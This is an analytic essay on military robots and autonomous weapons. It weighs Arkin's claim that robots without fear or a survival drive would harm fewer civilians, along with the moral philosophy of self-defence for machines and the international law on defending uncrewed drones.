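If robots are to behave better than soldiers, they must outperform soldiers who have had better training, as well as those who served in Iraq in 2006. Arkin thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. But Warner and colleagues found that a short course made a large difference. In the course, officers and sergeants spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing scenes from films such as *Platoon* with their troops, halfway through a 15-month deployment.

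The share of surveyed soldiers in the brigade who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 per cent before the training to 5.0 per cent three months after it. Reports of hitting or kicking noncombatants fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance. The later group had been through more of several kinds of combat event, so lighter combat doesn't explain the improvement.

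The study had no control group, and soldiers whose own leaders have discussed ethics with them may be less willing to admit misconduct, even anonymously. Warner and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the drop, partly because they waited three months before asking. If an hour or so of discussion can produce even half of that drop, it protects civilians much more cheaply than designing a new kind of robot would. Discussion may do less for a soldier who has two seconds to decide about a car, the situation in which Arkin's robot should have its largest advantage.

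### What people would accept

Arkin also designed an online survey with Moshkina to find out what the military, robotics researchers, policymakers and the general public think of robots that kill. They asked about three kinds of fighter: a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's direct control, and an autonomous robot. They wrote two versions with the questions in opposite orders and assigned people to them at random, so that the order wouldn't skew the results.

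Twenty people took part in a pilot survey. The paper came out while the main survey was still open, so it describes the method and contains no results. Some of the questions relate to Arkin's argument, including whether a robot should be able to refuse an order and whether emotions would be useful in a military robot. But even complete answers would show only what people find acceptable, not whether a fearless robot would kill fewer civilians.

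### Telling a farmer from a fighter

Many critics think the main problem is recognising who is a civilian. Even a calm soldier can mistake a farmer for a fighter, and so can a robot. Heyns named three obstacles: existing sensors weren't good enough (here he cited the roboticist Noel Sharkey), robots couldn't understand context, and the legal definition of a noncombatant was hard to turn into a computer program. A robot might not be able to tell that a man was wounded or trying to surrender. In an insurgency, it would have to judge from people's behaviour whether they had joined the fighting.

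The point about sensors dates from 2013, and machine vision has improved greatly. Better vision helps less with the other two obstacles, because a sharper picture of a man digging beside a road at night doesn't show why he is digging. Arkin himself listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

His partial answer is that a robot that holds its fire doesn't have to classify everyone correctly. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people approach a guard robot in a month, ten of them intend to attack it, and its software classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. If the robot fires at everyone the software labels an attacker, it will shoot nine or ten attackers and about 50 civilians, even though it feels no fear. If it fires only at people who have already shot at it, it will probably shoot very few civilians, but up to ten attackers will get to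 shoot first.

A robot with nothing to lose can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, a rule that could be suicidal for a soldier. This doesn't make the robot's software any more accurate, but it does make the software's task easier, because after the first shot it only has to work out where the shot came from.

Arkin's own version is harder to build than the rule about returning fire, because the software must accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong, even in villages and weather unlike anything in its training data. An instruction to hold fire below 99 per cent certainty does not help if the software calculates a 99.5 per cent chance that a child's toy is a rifle.

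*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that the critics set the wrong test because they misunderstand the legal duty and ignore how militaries develop and use autonomous weapons. On this view, a weapon may be lawful because of where a commander sends it, even if it couldn't pick out a civilian in a crowd.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) reports that militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. These limits are a reasonable way to keep civilians safe, but they also mean that the weapons' record can't show whether they would spare civilians, so it is no evidence for Arkin's argument. The ICRC also warns that militaries are tending to loosen the limits on where they use such weapons and what they attack with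 them. If that continues, evidence about whether the weapons spare civilians will come from real battles.

A further-reaching objection comes from *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014), which proves that no computer can always identify the right choice, even when it has all the facts. In the paper's example, a robot must decide whether to release an engineer whose railway software may contain a hidden instruction to send a train towards workers. To be right every time, the robot would need a method for telling whether any given program will ever reach a particular instruction. No such method exists, because it would also solve the halting problem, the provably impossible task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. The proof does little to weaken Arkin's case, because he promised a robot that is better than a soldier, not one that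 is always right. The proof also concerns computer programs rather than people at a checkpoint, and it doesn't show that soldiers would do any better.

### When someone gives the order

Removing fear does not prevent killings that someone has ordered. Arkin reproduces a list, from a book by Hugo Slim, of twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocide, revenge, punishment, looting, and killing people who might become fighters later. Only recklessness and accident closely resemble the case of the frightened soldier at the checkpoint. Arkin replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and will probably remain so. He may be right, but a commander with these motives can still order a robot to kill civilians.

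Sassóli found it more reasonable to expect lawful behaviour from someone designing a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier in battle. Englert and colleagues predicted that the most powerful users might instead want robots to cross legal and moral limits, and would deliberately program them to do so. Even a calm, well-rested designer works for an employer, who may want such a robot.

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders to harm civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that compassion can be an important check on killing civilians, and that a dictator could use emotionless robots against his own people without fearing that they would turn on him. The Army survey gives this only mixed support. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the troops thought all noncombatants should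 count as insurgents. Yet most reported no mistreatment, so something restrained them, whether compassion, discipline or fear of a court martial.

Robots might make crimes easier to prove. Heyns noted that a robot can leave a digital trail, and Arkin hoped that robots working alongside soldiers would report what they saw. Such reports could help, because fewer than half of the troops in the Army survey said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. But the digital trail belongs to the army that sent the robot. It will help to catch soldiers who break the rules but may do nothing about a government that wrote bad rules.

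Militaries might also fight more often if they risked losing robots instead of soldiers. Heyns argued that commanders may send robots more readily than soldiers, and that total casualties could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. For example, if robots halved the civilian deaths per raid but a commander ordered three times as many raids, civilian deaths would rise by half. Whether commanders would do this is unknown, but the reduction in deaths that Arkin predicts for each encounter would not necessarily mean fewer deaths overall.

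### Whether commanders will let the robot die

Arkin is surely right that engineers can build a robot with no survival drive. Israel's Harpy already destroys itself in every attack. But his argument holds only if the owner is willing to lose the robot, and the owner of an expensive robot may not be. Lin and colleagues questioned leaving costly robots defenceless for this reason. Heyns gives the example of Taranis, a British prototype combat drone. It could attack a target only with authorisation from its mission command, but it could also defend itself against enemy aircraft.

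The price of good sensors makes this worse. Another of Arkin's six reasons is that robots will have better sensors than soldiers, including radar that works through walls. A robot with these sensors would be good at recognising civilians, but its owner would be reluctant to lose it. A cheap robot is easier to sacrifice, but its sensors may show little more than a blurred figure.

There are ways around this. Sensors get cheaper, and the Ukrainian gun robot that held a road junction relied on aerial drones to watch the approaches, so the machine at risk didn't have to carry every sensor. A commander could also order a costly robot to retreat when it is unsure about a person, which protects both of them. The restraint Arkin describes is compatible with retreating to save the robot but not with shooting to save it, because permission to shoot would give the robot the same incentive as a frightened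 soldier, even though it feels no fear.

### People who already shoot from safety

If fear for one's own life is a major cause of wrongful shootings, people who shoot from a safe place should commit fewer of them. Militaries have employed such people for decades. Predator crews worked from a trailer, and the operators of Ukraine's gun robots sit in shelters.

Arkin himself wrote that abuses of armed drones were well documented even with a human operator directly in charge, and cited press reports from 2010 that blamed drone operators for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. He worried that flying drones from Nevada allowed "numbed killing", in which distance hides the fact that the victims are human. Heyns similarly wrote that killing generally becomes easier as distance grows. Both relied on David Grossman's book *On Killing*.

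Killing is easier from a distance, but that doesn't mean more of it is wrongful. A drone crew that feels very little may still wait longer to shoot than a patrol under fire, because nothing forces it to shoot. Neither Arkin nor Heyns gives rates of wrongful killing by people in danger and by people in safety. A fair comparison would be difficult, because drone crews can watch a house for hours and attack different targets from those an infantry patrol meets.

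Remote operators are also imperfect stand-ins for robots because they still get angry, bored and tired. If soldiers on the ground are calling for help, an operator may be afraid for them and shoot too early. The drone cases show that removing personal danger isn't enough to prevent wrongful killing, but they leave open whether it helps.

Arkin's claim about what engineers can build is therefore sound, while his claim about fear is plausible but unmeasured. Whether a robot can safely hold fire, as he claims, depends on its software, its owner and who is standing behind it. No one has tested whether holding fire would save civilians overall. A direct test would put soldiers, remote operators and robots through the same staged checkpoint, with the same confused drivers and a few attackers, and count the wrong shots. It should include some runs in which the robot has orders to protect itself.

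## Is it ever right to kill a person to save a machine?

Ordering a robot to protect itself would give it a permission that people already have. A soldier may shoot a man who is about to kill her, and hardly anyone thinks she does wrong. Whether the same permission makes sense for a machine depends on why the soldier has it.

### Where the right to kill comes from

In *Self-Defense* (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson based the right to kill in self-defense on the victim's right to life. She argued that a person who will otherwise violate your right to life loses his right not to be killed by you, even if he is not to blame. Thomson thought you may kill an attacker who has gone temporarily mad, and even an innocent man who has fallen off a cliff and will crush you when he lands.

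Jeff McMahan puts more weight on what the attacker has done. He argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people become liable to defensive killing by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. The falling man isn't responsible for the threat he poses, so he isn't liable. A careful motorist whose brakes fail as she approaches a pedestrian is liable, though only barely, because she chose to drive knowing that cars sometimes kill people.

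Both philosophers accept two limits. The first is necessity, which requires the defender to use the least harmful method that will work. The second is proportionality in its self-defence sense, which rules out shooting a man to stop him treading on your foot, even if nothing else would stop him.

On either account, the argument starts with a person who faces death or something almost as bad, such as rape or maiming. Destroying a robot needn't involve any such person. Roff (2015) points out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* that nothing can pose a lethal threat to an autonomous weapon, so imminent harm to one amounts to property damage. Any reason to kill for a robot must therefore come from the interests of people who own it, need its mission done, or depend on it for their safety.

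Ownership is the weakest of these, though there is a clever argument for it. Money saves lives, so destroying an expensive machine indirectly causes deaths. American transport regulators think it worth spending roughly $13 million to prevent one death. By that measure, losing a $176 million Global Hawk is as bad as about 13 deaths, and killing one vandal to save it would be justified. But the vandal doesn't threaten 13 people. He makes a budget smaller, and officials then decide what to go without. Self-defence covers people who threaten lives, and extending it to people who cause financial losses would justify killing to stop most large frauds, including shooting a fleeing embezzler.

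How much a robot's mission counts toward justifying a killing depends on the mission's purpose. Warning a platoon of ambushes may save lives, while photographing a port protects nobody directly. In war, an army may also kill to gain a military advantage, but it may attack only lawful targets, and a person doesn't become one just by interfering with a mission.

### An enemy soldier shoots at a robot

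During a war, an enemy soldier who fires at a robotic gun carrier was already a lawful target before he fired, and he remains one unless he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Lazar (2017) notes that the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives combatants the right to take part directly in hostilities, whatever cause they fight for. In return, the other side may attack them. An army that lets its robot shoot this soldier in self-defence therefore adds nothing to what it could already order.

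The extra permission to fire in self-defence matters only when the person shooting at the robot isn't a lawful target, or when nobody can tell, as with a farmer who mistakes the robot for a thief. A self-defence mode would therefore make a difference mainly in the hard cases, which weakens the argument for it.

The moral position is less clear than the legal one. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, Seth Lazar's review of McMahan's book, describes Michael Walzer's theory that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten other people's lives. A soldier shooting at a robot isn't threatening anyone's life at that moment, so if he is liable to be killed, it must be because of what he and his army will do to people on other occasions.

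McMahan would also consider which side the soldier is on. If the robot belongs to an invader and the soldier is defending his town, he isn't responsible for any unjust threat, and the invader has no moral right to kill him, even to save the robot. The law treats him the same as the invader's own soldiers because courts and commanders can't settle who is in the right during a battle, and a rule that let each side decide for itself wouldn't protect anyone.

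### A civilian strips a patrol robot

A scrap collector who unbolts the camera from a patrol robot isn't threatening anyone. Killing him would be disproportionate, even if shooting him were the only way to save the camera. The robot may drive off, sound its siren, photograph him or call a patrol.

In *Building a Better WarBot* (2009), the philosopher Robert Sparrow recommends that ground robots in towns be able to talk to the people around them, and that designers consider alternatives to lethal weapons. He prefers to call these alternatives "sub-lethal" because they sometimes kill. Robots should therefore be careful about using even these weapons to protect themselves, since blinding a man with a rubber bullet is a very serious harm to inflict to save a camera.

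The case is harder if he is unbolting the machine gun. A stolen machine gun can kill a lot of people, and guards at a nuclear weapons store may shoot thieves for a similar reason. But he can't fire the gun while he is still unbolting it, so he isn't about to kill anyone, and he may only want the metal. If he swings the gun round towards a street, he becomes an ordinary attacker. A much better option than shooting him before then is to design the gun so that it won't fire once someone has removed it from its mount.

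### A crew seizes a sea drone in peacetime

Suppose a foreign patrol boat comes alongside an uncrewed vessel in peacetime and the boat's crew start winching the vessel aboard. Some of them may be sailors in uniform, but in peacetime their uniforms don't make them targets. They are taking property without hurting anyone.

The owner can still offer two serious reasons for stopping them. One is that the drone's secrets might lead to deaths in a later war. That harm is uncertain and distant, and wiping the memory prevents much of it without killing anyone, so shooting isn't necessary.

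The other possible justification is sovereignty. Philosophers disagree about whether a state is worth killing for in its own right. As Roff explains, collectivists think the state has a value independent of its members, while reductivists think killing in war needs the same kind of justification as killing between individuals. Reductivists struggle to explain why people may kill to resist a bloodless invasion, in which the invader will hurt them only if they resist. The sea drone is an easier case for them, because no individual is in danger and so nobody may shoot. A collectivist could call the seizure an affront to the state, but losing an uncrewed boat is a much smaller affront than losing a province. Instead of shooting, the state can protest, demand the drone back, impose sanctions or send a ship to block the thieves' way home.

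### An attack on a robot that shields a field hospital

Suppose that a robot beside a field hospital shoots down incoming rockets, and a gunman is about to disable it during a bombardment. If he succeeds, the next rocket will kill patients. He threatens the patients just as someone who cuts a hole in a lifeboat threatens the passengers, even though the sea will drown them. Killing him is justified if nothing less will stop him.

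Killing him is justified only because it protects the patients. The justification would be just as strong if he were about to blow up an old concrete wall that stopped the rockets, and it disappears when the patients leave. A robot with a rule to protect itself would keep shooting even after the tent was empty. To follow a rule to protect the patients instead, it would have to know whether anyone was still inside.

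Even when there are patients inside, they may be in less immediate danger than it seems. Suppose rockets come about once a day at random, each unblocked attack would kill five people, and a replacement robot can arrive in an hour. The chance of an attack in that hour is about 4 per cent, so the expected loss is about 0.2 lives. That doesn't rule out shooting, because a defender may kill several guilty attackers to save one innocent person. But the low risk makes it harder to claim that shooting is necessary, since the staff could spend the hour moving patients to a cellar. If the gunman is working with the people who fire the rockets, the 4 per cent figure no longer applies, because they will fire as soon as the robot is down.

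The attacker might also be a frightened villager who thinks the robot is about to shoot at his house. On Thomson's view, the hospital's guards may kill him because he will otherwise cause the patients' deaths. On McMahan's view, he is much less responsible than the gunman, and perhaps not liable at all, so the guards must take greater risks to stop him without killing him. A robot deciding how to respond to each man would have to judge what he believed.

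### How much risk soldiers must take

Most civilians killed in war are bystanders near a target. Soldiers can often reduce the danger to them by going closer and looking before they shoot, but this puts the soldiers in more danger. Israeli and American scholars have had a well-known dispute over how much of that danger soldiers must accept.

In 2005, the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin, later Israel's chief of military intelligence, argued that an army must put the safety of its troops above that of enemy civilians in territory it doesn't control. The safety of its own civilians, and of others under its effective control, comes before that of its troops (Luban 2011, *Risk Taking and Force Protection*). In their view, a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and the state needs a justification for endangering him.

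Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 with four versions of a story in which the militant group Hezbollah captures a kibbutz and Israeli troops have to retake it. In successive versions, the civilians inside are Israelis, American Jews who support Israel, American protesters against Israeli policy, and Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. Each change seems too small to alter how careful the troops should be. If so, the troops owe the Lebanese villagers the same care they owe the Israelis. Their guideline, quoted in *Bombing civilians* (Rocker, 2009), is that an army should fight among the other side's civilians as carefully as it would among its own.

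Kasher and Yadlin objected in The New York Review of Books that the kibbutz is in Israel and so under effective Israeli control. Margalit and Walzer could easily answer that an army doesn't need to attack a place it controls. The two sides disagreed more substantially about what soldiers must do. Kasher and Yadlin agreed that an army must accept some "cost" to reduce harm to civilians, and pointed to more than 150,000 warning phone calls in the Gaza operation of 2008–09, but said this didn't have to mean danger to soldiers. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people always stay behind after a warning because they are old, ill or have nowhere to go. Finding out whether anyone has stayed usually means sending a soldier to look.

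The political scientist Shlomo Avineri thought the demand for equal care preposterous, since no elected government would risk its troops for enemy civilians as it would for its own. Margalit and Walzer then narrowed their claim, saying that a state must protect foreigners only from the dangers it creates by attacking. That seems right, and Luban relies on the same point in defending a similar position. Soldiers have a special duty to protect their own people from the enemy, but anyone who uses violence has a duty to protect innocent people from it.

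None of this settles how much risk soldiers must accept, and Luban notes that the laws of war never directly state it. McMahan calls the view that favours soldiers the "priority of combatants", and says that nobody can define it precisely because it concerns trade-offs between risks that nobody can estimate even roughly. A US Army major who had fought in Iraq told Luban that a soldier might not have to value his life below a civilian's, but "must not treat his own life as more valuable".

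### When there is no soldier to protect

Luban compares tactics with what he calls the risk transfer ratio. It is the extra risk to civilians from the tactic that is safer for soldiers, divided by the risk that soldiers avoid by using it:

risk transfer ratio = increase in civilian risk ÷ decrease in soldiers' risk

Suppose that searching a house exposes each civilian inside to a 1 per cent risk of death and each soldier to a 5 per cent risk. Shelling it from a distance raises the civilians' risk to 10 per cent and lowers the soldiers' to zero. Shelling therefore adds 9 percentage points to each civilian's risk and removes 5 from each soldier's, a ratio of 1.8. Luban thinks it would be wrong for the soldiers to avoid a smaller risk by imposing a larger one on the civilians, because that treats the soldiers' lives as worth more.

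Suppose a robot searches the house instead. Each tactic poses the same risk to civilians as before, but the soldiers' risk is zero either way, so the ratio's denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. Shelling the house would raise the civilians' risk by nine points without making any person safer, and no resolution of the scholars' dispute about soldiers could justify that.

Even Kasher and Yadlin's position supports this conclusion, although they weren't writing about robots. Their case for putting troops first is based on concern for the conscript's life. A later letter to The New York Review of Books made the same argument, contrasting Israel's conscripts with professional soldiers, for whom death is an occupational risk. Robots aren't conscripts, so this argument doesn't apply to them. And if an army must accept losses that don't endanger its soldiers, it must accept the destruction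 of a robot.

Luban takes an example from Walzer about Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had orders to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though Germans might have come out shooting. Luban supposes that if Germans were in the cellar, the shout raised Richards's risk of death or injury from zero to 50 per cent. People can reasonably disagree about whether every soldier must take that risk, but not about whether a robot must, since it can stand at the top of the stairs, shout, wait and even go down to look.

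Using a robot doesn't always remove the risk to soldiers. Sparrow thinks that operators who are out of danger should err on the side of caution when they decide whether to kill, but adds that other friendly troops may be nearby and need a quick decision. He also warns that commanders may send people to rescue a valuable robot, and suspected that this had already happened with Predators in Iraq and Afghanistan. But a commander can usually leave the robot where it is, so it would be perverse to count the danger of a rescue as a reason to shoot civilians.

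The robot's military usefulness can still matter. When an army attacks a lawful target, preserving its equipment is arguably part of the military advantage it weighs against harm to civilians. Luban discusses a related argument, that soldiers matter more than civilians because they are "military assets" as well as human beings. He rejects it as double counting because it adds a soldier's usefulness to the worth of his life but ignores the usefulness of a civilian, who may be a nurse or somebody's mother. A robot has only its usefulness, which might justify a little more damage to an empty building, but it is very hard to see how it could justify a death.

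### Killing without risk

Some people think that using robots this way also undermines the right to kill enemy soldiers. Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, argued this in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, so guilt can't justify killing them. According to Kahn, soldiers may kill each other because each side endangers the other and each soldier may defend himself. If one side faces no danger, its soldiers aren't defending themselves. They then need the kind of justification for killing that police need, and police may not shoot people merely for belonging to an opposing force.

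NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 was the obvious example. Its pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and none died in combat. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) says the policy was meant to remove opposition to the war at home. The Hungarian colonel Attila Tarjáni (2025), in *A kockázatmentes háború paradoxona*, has since applied Kahn's paradox to AI and autonomous systems, which could reduce the risk further by removing the pilot.

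Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gave the best-known defence of drones. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) explains that his argument starts from a principle of unnecessary risk. Other things being equal, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to a lethal risk that doesn't help achieve it. A drone can often do the job without putting a pilot at such risk. So if the mission is just and the drone does it equally well, the commander must use the drone. Few would dispute this in bomb disposal, where Sparrow calls robots "ethically mandated where possible".

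Strawser's principle is about what a commander owes to his own side. It doesn't cover Kahn's question, which is what makes it permissible to kill the people on the other side. Strawser has to assume an answer to that question by starting with a just mission.

A better reply to Kahn is that the permission to kill depends on a threat to somebody, though not necessarily to the shooter. A police marksman who shoots a hostage-taker from a distant roof may be in no danger, but the shot is still justified because it protects the hostage. An army of robots can therefore fight soldiers who are attacking its country's towns. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise challenges the claim that a combatant must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice before deciding to use lethal force.

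This reply justifies a lot of killing by people who face no risk themselves, but not killing to protect the robot. If there were no hostage, and someone were about to set fire to the marksman's empty car, the marksman would not be justified in killing him. Kahn is probably wrong about war as a whole, but his argument works well against a robot that kills in its own defence.

Roff reaches a conclusion close to Kahn's with a different argument. Roff considers a state that answers an unjust invasion with autonomous weapons alone, a case chosen so that nobody could justify the fighting by pointing to the lives of the defender's soldiers. Roff argues that the state must add up benefits minus harms over every later round of the war, and that the total must not fall below zero, even if using the weapons looks very beneficial to the defender at first. The weapons may fail, so that people have to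 fight after all. They may also make the enemy angrier and less willing to negotiate, and start an arms race. Roff concludes that even the clearest defensive war would be disproportionate if a state fought it this way.

Roff admits that these arguments are conjectural and that it can seem perverse to require a state to put people in danger when machines could take their place. The evidence on resentment comes mostly from American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the United States wasn't repelling an invasion. People may feel differently about robots that don't leave the country they defend.

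Heyns's worry that commanders will send robots more readily than soldiers applies to starting wars too. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, see some sense in it, but reply that the same reasoning would count against body armour and battlefield medicine. Drones also pose some risk to the people who operate them. *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* quotes Brandon Bryant, who operated a drone's sensors for the US Air Force and described killing as "a soul-crushing experience". If moral injuries like this are common, sending a drone doesn't spare people as much as Strawser's argument assumes. Letting the robot decide when to shoot might spare its operators some of this harm, but it would remove the person who could have decided not to shoot.

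### The right to fight off a robot

People may defend themselves against robots. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, think this so obvious for real physical attacks that they focus on harder cases. They discuss American law and civilian life, including a landowner who shoots down a trespassing drone and an office worker who shoves a robot that has rolled over his foot. The law can treat a person's fear of a robot as reasonable even if the robot is harmless.

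How much force a person may use against a robot depends on what it threatens. In an interview in GE's *Robot Law*, Froomkin said that a person must compare, in a split second, the drone's value with the harm it might do, which means that "the fancier the drone looks, the less right you have to damage it". That makes sense when the drone threatens a greenhouse or someone's privacy, but its price hardly matters when it threatens a life. Froomkin and Colangelo wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that life is worth far more than property under the law, and that people have the most freedom to act when the threat comes from a mere object.

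Suppose an armed patrol robot stops in front of a man and turns its gun towards him. It is only scanning him, but he can't know that, so he hits its sensor mast with an iron bar. He has made a reasonable mistake and damaged some property. If the robot classifies the blow as an attack and shoots, it kills a man who was entitled to hit it.

Suppose two people each mistakenly think the other is about to shoot, and one of them fires first. The survivor may have an excuse, because he believed his own life was in danger. If a robot kills a man in the same kind of encounter, its owner can't use that excuse, because only the man's life was at risk.

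A robot that shoots back also gives people better grounds to attack it. If residents know that a blow, or something the software mistakes for one, can get them killed, it is more reasonable for them to fear the robot and disable it before it notices them. The army then sees each attack as another reason to let its robots defend themselves. Froomkin and Colangelo propose preventing this cycle by banning armed robots and requiring all others to carry lights and markings that show what they can do.

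That proposal suits a city at peace better than a battlefield, where a robot with lights on it would soon be destroyed. Soldiers who attack a robot as part of an unjust invasion also have less claim to be acting rightfully. But armies use patrol robots in places where civilians live, and a civilian is no less entitled to defend himself when the robot pointing a gun at him belongs to an army. At a minimum, a robot that can talk should say what it is doing before it points anything at anyone.

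### If the robot had a life to lose

All of this assumes that destroying a robot doesn't harm the robot itself. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some AI systems could realistically soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally, and that AI companies should start checking their systems for signs of this. Lin and colleagues had already suggested that it might one day be appropriate to treat very autonomous robots as "quasi-persons". If a robot could suffer, destroying it would harm the robot as well as its owner. That still wouldn't justify killing someone to save it. Most people think that dogs have interests, but very few think that a police dog's handler may kill a person to save the dog. In 2004, Sparrow proposed a demanding test in which a hospital losing power can save either a patient or an intelligent machine. The machine would pass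 if choosing between them was as hard as choosing between two patients.

A robot that passed would have an unusual claim to self-defence. If its owner kept a recent copy of its memory and software, losing the body might be more like an injury than a death, and killing a person to prevent it would be disproportionate. Without a copy, the designer would have a worse problem than whether to let the robot shoot, because the army would have built someone to send where it didn't want to send a soldier. Accepting the robot's destruction would then be no easier to justify than accepting a conscript's death, and the obvious remedy would be to use a simpler machine instead.

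## What does the law allow in defence of an uncrewed vehicle?

When someone attacks a navy's drone boat in peacetime, three sets of rules bear on whether the boat may shoot back. The UN Charter governs when one state may use force against another, rules of engagement govern when an officer may open fire, and weapons policy governs what engineers may put on the boat. Permission under one doesn't imply permission under the others. For example, a navy can own a lawful gun that its officers have orders not to use, and an officer can follow her orders and still put her country in breach of the Charter.

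The Charter's drafters did not have to consider uncrewed warships. The American directive on autonomous weapons explicitly covers uncrewed craft. Oddly, it makes a gun that picks its own targets easier to approve when the gun protects a robot than when it protects sailors.

### When a state may answer with force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Neither article refers to property. The Security Council could authorise force over a lost drone, but any of its five permanent members can veto that, so the state that owned it will normally have to argue that the loss was an armed attack. These rules matter mainly in peacetime, because in a war each side may attack the other's forces.

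Lawyers disagree about how serious an attack has to be to justify self-defence. In 1986, in a case Nicaragua had brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reserved the term "armed attack" for the "most grave forms of the use of force". The court distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident" by its scale and effects, but didn't say how much damage was enough.

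The court came closer to addressing an attack on a single vessel in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s and claimed self-defence, citing a missile strike on the tanker Sea Isle City and a mine that damaged the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts. The judges rejected the claim, partly because they found the evidence against Iran "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". But they left open whether mining a single warship could be enough to justify self-defence, and whether several small attacks could together count as an armed attack. The frigate had a crew, so the ruling is only a limited guide to attacks on uncrewed vessels.

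The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack. William Taft, a former State Department legal adviser, argued that states forced to wait for a grave attack would then hit back much harder. Other scholars have questioned whether events since 1986 support this prediction. As far as Stamper knew in 2021, no other country had adopted the American view, though a group of legal experts at Chatham House, a London think tank, had come close to it.

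Very little state practice bears on the question. States claiming self-defence have often cited damage to property, but according to Stamper, in every Article 51 letter to the Security Council between 1945 and 2018, the damage came with a breach of territory or a risk to life. The United States broke this pattern after Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone in 2019. An American letter that August called the shootdown one of several "hostile acts", a term from rules of engagement. Another, in January 2020, justified the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and called the shootdown an "armed attack".

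No other government clearly endorsed that. Britain urged de-escalation and took no legal position, and a UN special rapporteur called the classification "questionable". The lawyers Ashley Deeks and Scott Anderson thought most observers would allow only responses short of military force, partly because the attack couldn't have killed anyone.

### Stamper's case for defending a drone

Stamper argues that destroying a drone can be an armed attack even under the ICJ's stricter test. Lawyers already treat military units abroad as "external manifestations" of the state, which the state may defend much as it defends its territory. She sees no reason to exclude a naval drone. Her best support comes from the law on cyberattacks. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to that law, a group of experts agreed that a cyber operation could be an armed attack if it caused significant damage to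 property, even if it hurt nobody. Some of them thought Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was an armed attack.

The centrifuge analogy is good evidence that an armed attack needn't threaten anyone's life, but much weaker evidence that destroying one drone could be an armed attack. The centrifuges were on Iranian soil and belonged to a national nuclear programme, whereas most drones are small, replaceable and, in the cases that trouble Stamper, far from their own country. The loss of a Global Hawk might count as significant damage, but the loss of a $20,000 quadcopter surely wouldn't, unless it was one of dozens lost in a series of attacks.

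Stamper relies on four limits from customary law to keep her reading of the law from leading to war. The victim must know who was responsible (attribution), have no adequate peaceful option (necessity), use proportionate force (proportionality), and act without undue delay (immediacy).

An attack is harder to attribute when the vehicle has no crew, because nobody was there to see it. The drone's own video may help, but releasing it can reveal what the drone's sensors can do. Proof also takes time, which makes it harder to meet the requirement of immediacy. After South Korea lost the warship Cheonan in 2010, investigators took months to establish that North Korea had sunk it. South Korea then took the matter to the Security Council.

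The lack of a crew matters most for the requirement of necessity. Stamper expects diplomacy to resolve most single incidents, as it did when China seized an American underwater drone in 2016 and then returned it. She also suggests an international tribunal to award compensation, which is sensible because a drone, unlike a sailor, can be replaced with money. A state that could seek compensation will have trouble arguing that force was its last resort. Stamper thinks force may still be necessary if attacks continue despite talks, or if losing the craft would ruin a mission or expose important secrets.

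In 2019, President Trump said that the deaths he expected from striking Iran wouldn't be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Stamper thinks he compared the wrong things. In her view, the law of self-defence between states requires force to be proportionate to the continuing threat, and the size of the last attack doesn't cap it. But her test could easily have led him to the same decision not to strike. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and Stamper notes that no further attacks seemed to be coming. Without a continuing threat, even a strike that killed nobody would have been hard to justify.

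Stamper is more permissive about a craft that defends itself on the spot. She thinks that using its own weapons against an immediate threat is "highly unlikely to be disproportionate", and that it may mean destroying only an incoming missile. That seems right for a missile, but her confidence is misplaced if the threat is a boat with five people in it, because the defender may have to kill all five to save a machine. She also says the defender should first use warning shots and similar steps if there is time.

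She also opposes firing early. A state may act before an attack only if it faces a threat of irreparable harm, and the loss of one drone is rarely irreparable. She makes an exception when an attack is so close that there is "no moment for deliberation", a phrase from a nineteenth-century dispute over the steamer Caroline. The same formula requires that the defender have "no choice of means". An uncrewed boat, unlike a crewed one, can nearly always let itself be hit. Stamper doesn't count that as a choice, but other lawyers might, particularly those representing the people in the other boat.

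### Whether an uncrewed boat is a ship

A state can more easily claim a right to defend an uncrewed craft if the craft is legally a ship, but it is unsettled whether many of them are. The international collision regulations define a vessel as a craft that people use, or could use, for transportation on water. A small drone that carries only its own sensors does not clearly meet that definition.

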